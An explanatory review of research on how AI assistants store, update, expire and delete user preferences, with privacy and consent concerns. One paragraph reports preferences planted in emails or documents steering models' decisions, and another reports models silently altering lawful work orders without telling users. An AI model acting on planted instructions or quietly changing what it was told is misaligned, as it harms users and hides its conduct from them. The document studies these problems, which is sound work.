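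In a smaller experiment on 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received only the relevant conversations and scored 27 and 58 per cent, no better than with the full six-month history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A user's answer to a well-timed question would supply such a sentence, so this is good indirect evidence for asking again, although GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time even with the added sentence.

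Letting the assistant infer the new preference and update the rule by itself would be risky. When three people read the conversation about the event and knew the old preference, most of them picked the intended new one in 87 per cent of 60 cases. A chief executive, for example, may still like Socratic discussion. Also, 59 per cent of the questions are about changed preferences, whereas most of the experiences in the human study left preferences largely unchanged. An assistant that rewrote its rules after every new job or house move would often replace a correct rule with a wrong one.

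Chao and colleagues tested how systems handle lapsed information in 400 scenarios, with three requests for each. For the cyclist with the injured leg, one request asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes the old habit and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan. The last asks for a commute plan and mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg. The best system got 55.2 per cent of the requests right. Systems often retrieved the new information but didn't act on it. The injury is also likely to be temporary, so the assistant should suspend the cycling rule for a while instead of deleting it and having to learn it again.

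Models do much better when the user announces a change, as the simulated users in *Why Bother Me Again?* do in all 20 of its change events. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested models on conversations in which the user states a new preference and later mentions the old one only as history. GPT-4o, already an old model, never returned the old preference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, returned it 15 per cent of the time, and 37 per cent when the mention of the old preference came closer to the question.

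Some changes are harder to classify. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on how preferences change, describes people who plan to wait for a later reward but choose an immediate one when the time comes. A user who told the assistant in March to decline crowded events may want to go to one in June, and it isn't obvious which preference the assistant should follow. The review adds that acting on a preference can change it. If the assistant declines every crowded event, the user may never find out that they have started to enjoy them.

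### What the user agreed to

Developers who reward an assistant for learning about its users may end up with one that asks too much and keeps too much. Wang and colleagues count disclosure risk only once, when the user answers, but they count the benefits over every later task. By that method, almost any fact is worth asking for if it will be useful often enough, however sensitive it is. But a stored answer remains exposed for as long as the company holds it. If the harm from that exposure outweighs the benefit of better bookings each month, the user is worse off the longer the company keeps the answer.

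In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) argue that the law should by default require data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect, use and share only the personal information it needs. They would allow exceptions only where users have given informed consent. They would judge need by the tasks the user has authorised, because companies tend to define their own purposes as broadly as "improving services". By that standard, an assistant has little justification for asking about aeroplane seats while it books a hotel. Supporters of asking ahead could reply that someone who hands over a year's travel arrangements has authorised the flights too. That seems right, but the argument is much weaker for a general instruction to "help me with my life".

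Kochar and colleagues sort what users might forbid into five categories: the presence of an AI agent, the collection of information, its later use (including sharing and human review), persistence, and the agent's freedom to act alone. Several of these apply to memory. A user might let an assistant use a dietary rule to book tonight's restaurant but forbid it to keep the rule, or let it keep the rule but forbid it to share the information. The team initially disagreed about how to treat data retention, which suggests this is one of the harder parts to define.

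Passing on a user's information is a concern when one agent hands work to another. In a travel example from Kochar and colleagues, the user's assistant gives their name and dates to a travel agent's software, which passes them to a hotel's. The user typically knows only the assistant they spoke to. The agents could pass on a stored rule, such as "always book a wheelchair-accessible room", in the same way.

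In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues read the documentation for 30 products from 18 companies and found 32 types of control that let someone limit what an AI product does or what happens to data. They judged that 24 of these fell within their scheme. The count is based on documentation, so it doesn't show how well the controls work.

A prohibition of this kind is itself a standing rule. Web users had a similar one in Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking websites not to track them, which failed because it relied on companies to regulate themselves. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California, which requires every browser to offer it from 2027. An assistant rule such as "never store anything about my health" likewise needs software or law to enforce it, since models don't reliably follow written rules.

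A different objection to silent inference is that the user never agreed to it. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in about 21 per cent of the 179,057 ChatGPT conversations they examined. ChatGPT saved nearly all its memories without an explicit request, and it tended to record passing symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. Someone who asked about two weeks of bad sleep might be treated as having insomnia in every later conversation. If ChatGPT had asked whether to remember the problem, the user could have refused or explained that it was temporary.

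This objection seems stronger the less users know about what the assistant has inferred, because they can decline a question but not an inference they don't know about. But asking can also draw out information the user would otherwise never have revealed.

Answering a question also doesn't mean agreeing to everything the assistant later does with the answer. Kochar and colleagues point out that people can't realistically weigh every request for consent, partly because some harms appear only after a company has combined many pieces of information. People have also learned from interfaces to click "agree" without thinking. A user who says "vegetarian" when the assistant asks about dinner has agreed to tell it, but hasn't clearly agreed to let it keep the answer for years.

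A stored rule may not come from the user. *Remembered as Brief* tested preferences planted in an email, a search result or a document. These led DeepSeek to decide for the user in 90 to 100 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 75 to 80 per cent, though two of the other three models were hardly affected. Software that stores rules should therefore record where each one came from.

### Remedies and their cost in questions

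The assistant can ask about a rule's scope by adding a few words to a question it was already going to ask, such as "Always an aisle seat, or only when you're alone?" This usually takes little extra effort to answer, although a rule with many exceptions could need several follow-up questions, and nobody can foresee every exception. In *CUPID*'s oracle results, the average score rose from 43 with all histories to 67 with only the relevant conversations. These results suggest how much knowing the right context could help, but they don't test whether users can describe that context in advance.

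An assistant can show the user a rule when it applies it, as in "I declined this because you avoid crowded events." The user has to read the notice but doesn't have to answer it. For promotional email, a weekly summary would be more bearable than a notice for each message. The notice has to arrive while the user can still undo the action, so it does little good if they are offline when the invitation needs a reply. It might also reassure people too much. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who could see their own preference in a recommendation checked the recommendation less carefully. The experiment didn't test notices about stored rules, but its result is a reason to test whether such notices lead users to miss mistakes, as well as whether users are satisfied with them.

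The assistant should also tell the user when it departs from a rule. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear work orders, such as drafting payment terms that the user had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it in 43 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the other 13 models combined. These were instructions for single tasks, but a model that silently changes a new order could presumably do the same to a rule stored months earlier.

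**Setting an expiry date.** A user with 14 rules, the average in ATRBench, would face 14 questions a year if each rule expired annually. The interval should depend on how often the assistant uses the rule. Suppose asking has a burden C, the rule has a chance p of lapsing each month, and the assistant uses it n times a month, losing L each time it is out of date. Asking every T months burdens the user by C/T per month. A lapsed rule stays in use for about T/2 months, so the average monthly loss is p × n × L × T/2. The total is smallest when the two amounts are equal:

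T = √(2C ÷ (p × n × L))

If a rule has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each month (an invented figure), and C = 0.15 and L = 0.05 as in the seat example, the assistant should ask someone who takes four flights a year about their seat preference every three and a half years. It should ask someone who receives 150 promotional emails a month about the deletion rule every two months. Both intervals assume that the user doesn't notice the mistake sooner, which is plausible for deleted email because the user never sees it.

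*HorizonBench* suggests that age is a poor guide to whether a preference still holds, though it didn't test expiry dates. Even when the user had expressed the preference within the past 14 days, the models chose the outdated reply in 48 per cent of their wrong answers. It would also be safer to keep a rule in force past its expiry date until the user has had a chance to renew it. If the rule lapsed while the user was offline, the assistant would go back to accepting crowded events.

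**Asking again after a conflict** takes up the user's time only when something suggests that a rule is out of date. Going by the human study in *HorizonBench*, one general question after each new experience ("Does the new job change anything about how I should handle your calendar?") would uncover a substantial change about one time in six. Separate questions about all six preferences would succeed only about 6 to 15 per cent of the time, excluding experiences that changed only one preference or all six. A real assistant would probably do worse, because the participants themselves had identified which preferences might change.

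The assistant also has to detect the conflict. In one *HorizonBench* experiment, models took notes with an explicit instruction to record changed preferences, then answered from those notes. They scored 21.5 and 42 per cent, lower than when they read the same conversations directly. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CupMem, that looks for affected memories whenever new information arrives, so a note about a broken leg can lead it to revise the note about cycling. An assistant that can ask the user has an easier job than either system, because it only has to suspect that the old rule no longer holds. *HorizonBench* can't show how often a model would ask well, because its multiple-choice questions don't let models ask.

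Making a rule easy to delete requires no questions from the assistant, but the user has to remember that the rule exists and find it. A readable profile helps. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes written taste profiles that Spotify generates for millions of listeners, some of which draw on listeners' feedback. The system could respond to requests for more of something, but had trouble with negation and short-term changes. It recommends music and isn't an assistant, but an assistant may also have to handle negations, such as "no crowded events", and short-term changes, such as a broken leg.

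Deleting an old rule may be safer than labelling it out of date, because the small model in *When Context Changes* made more mistakes when a reminder of the old preference came just before the question. But if the software deletes every trace of the rule, the assistant may infer it again from an old chat or ask the user about it again. To prevent that, the software would have to keep a note of what the user doesn't want it to store or ask about, and some users won't want it to keep even that note.
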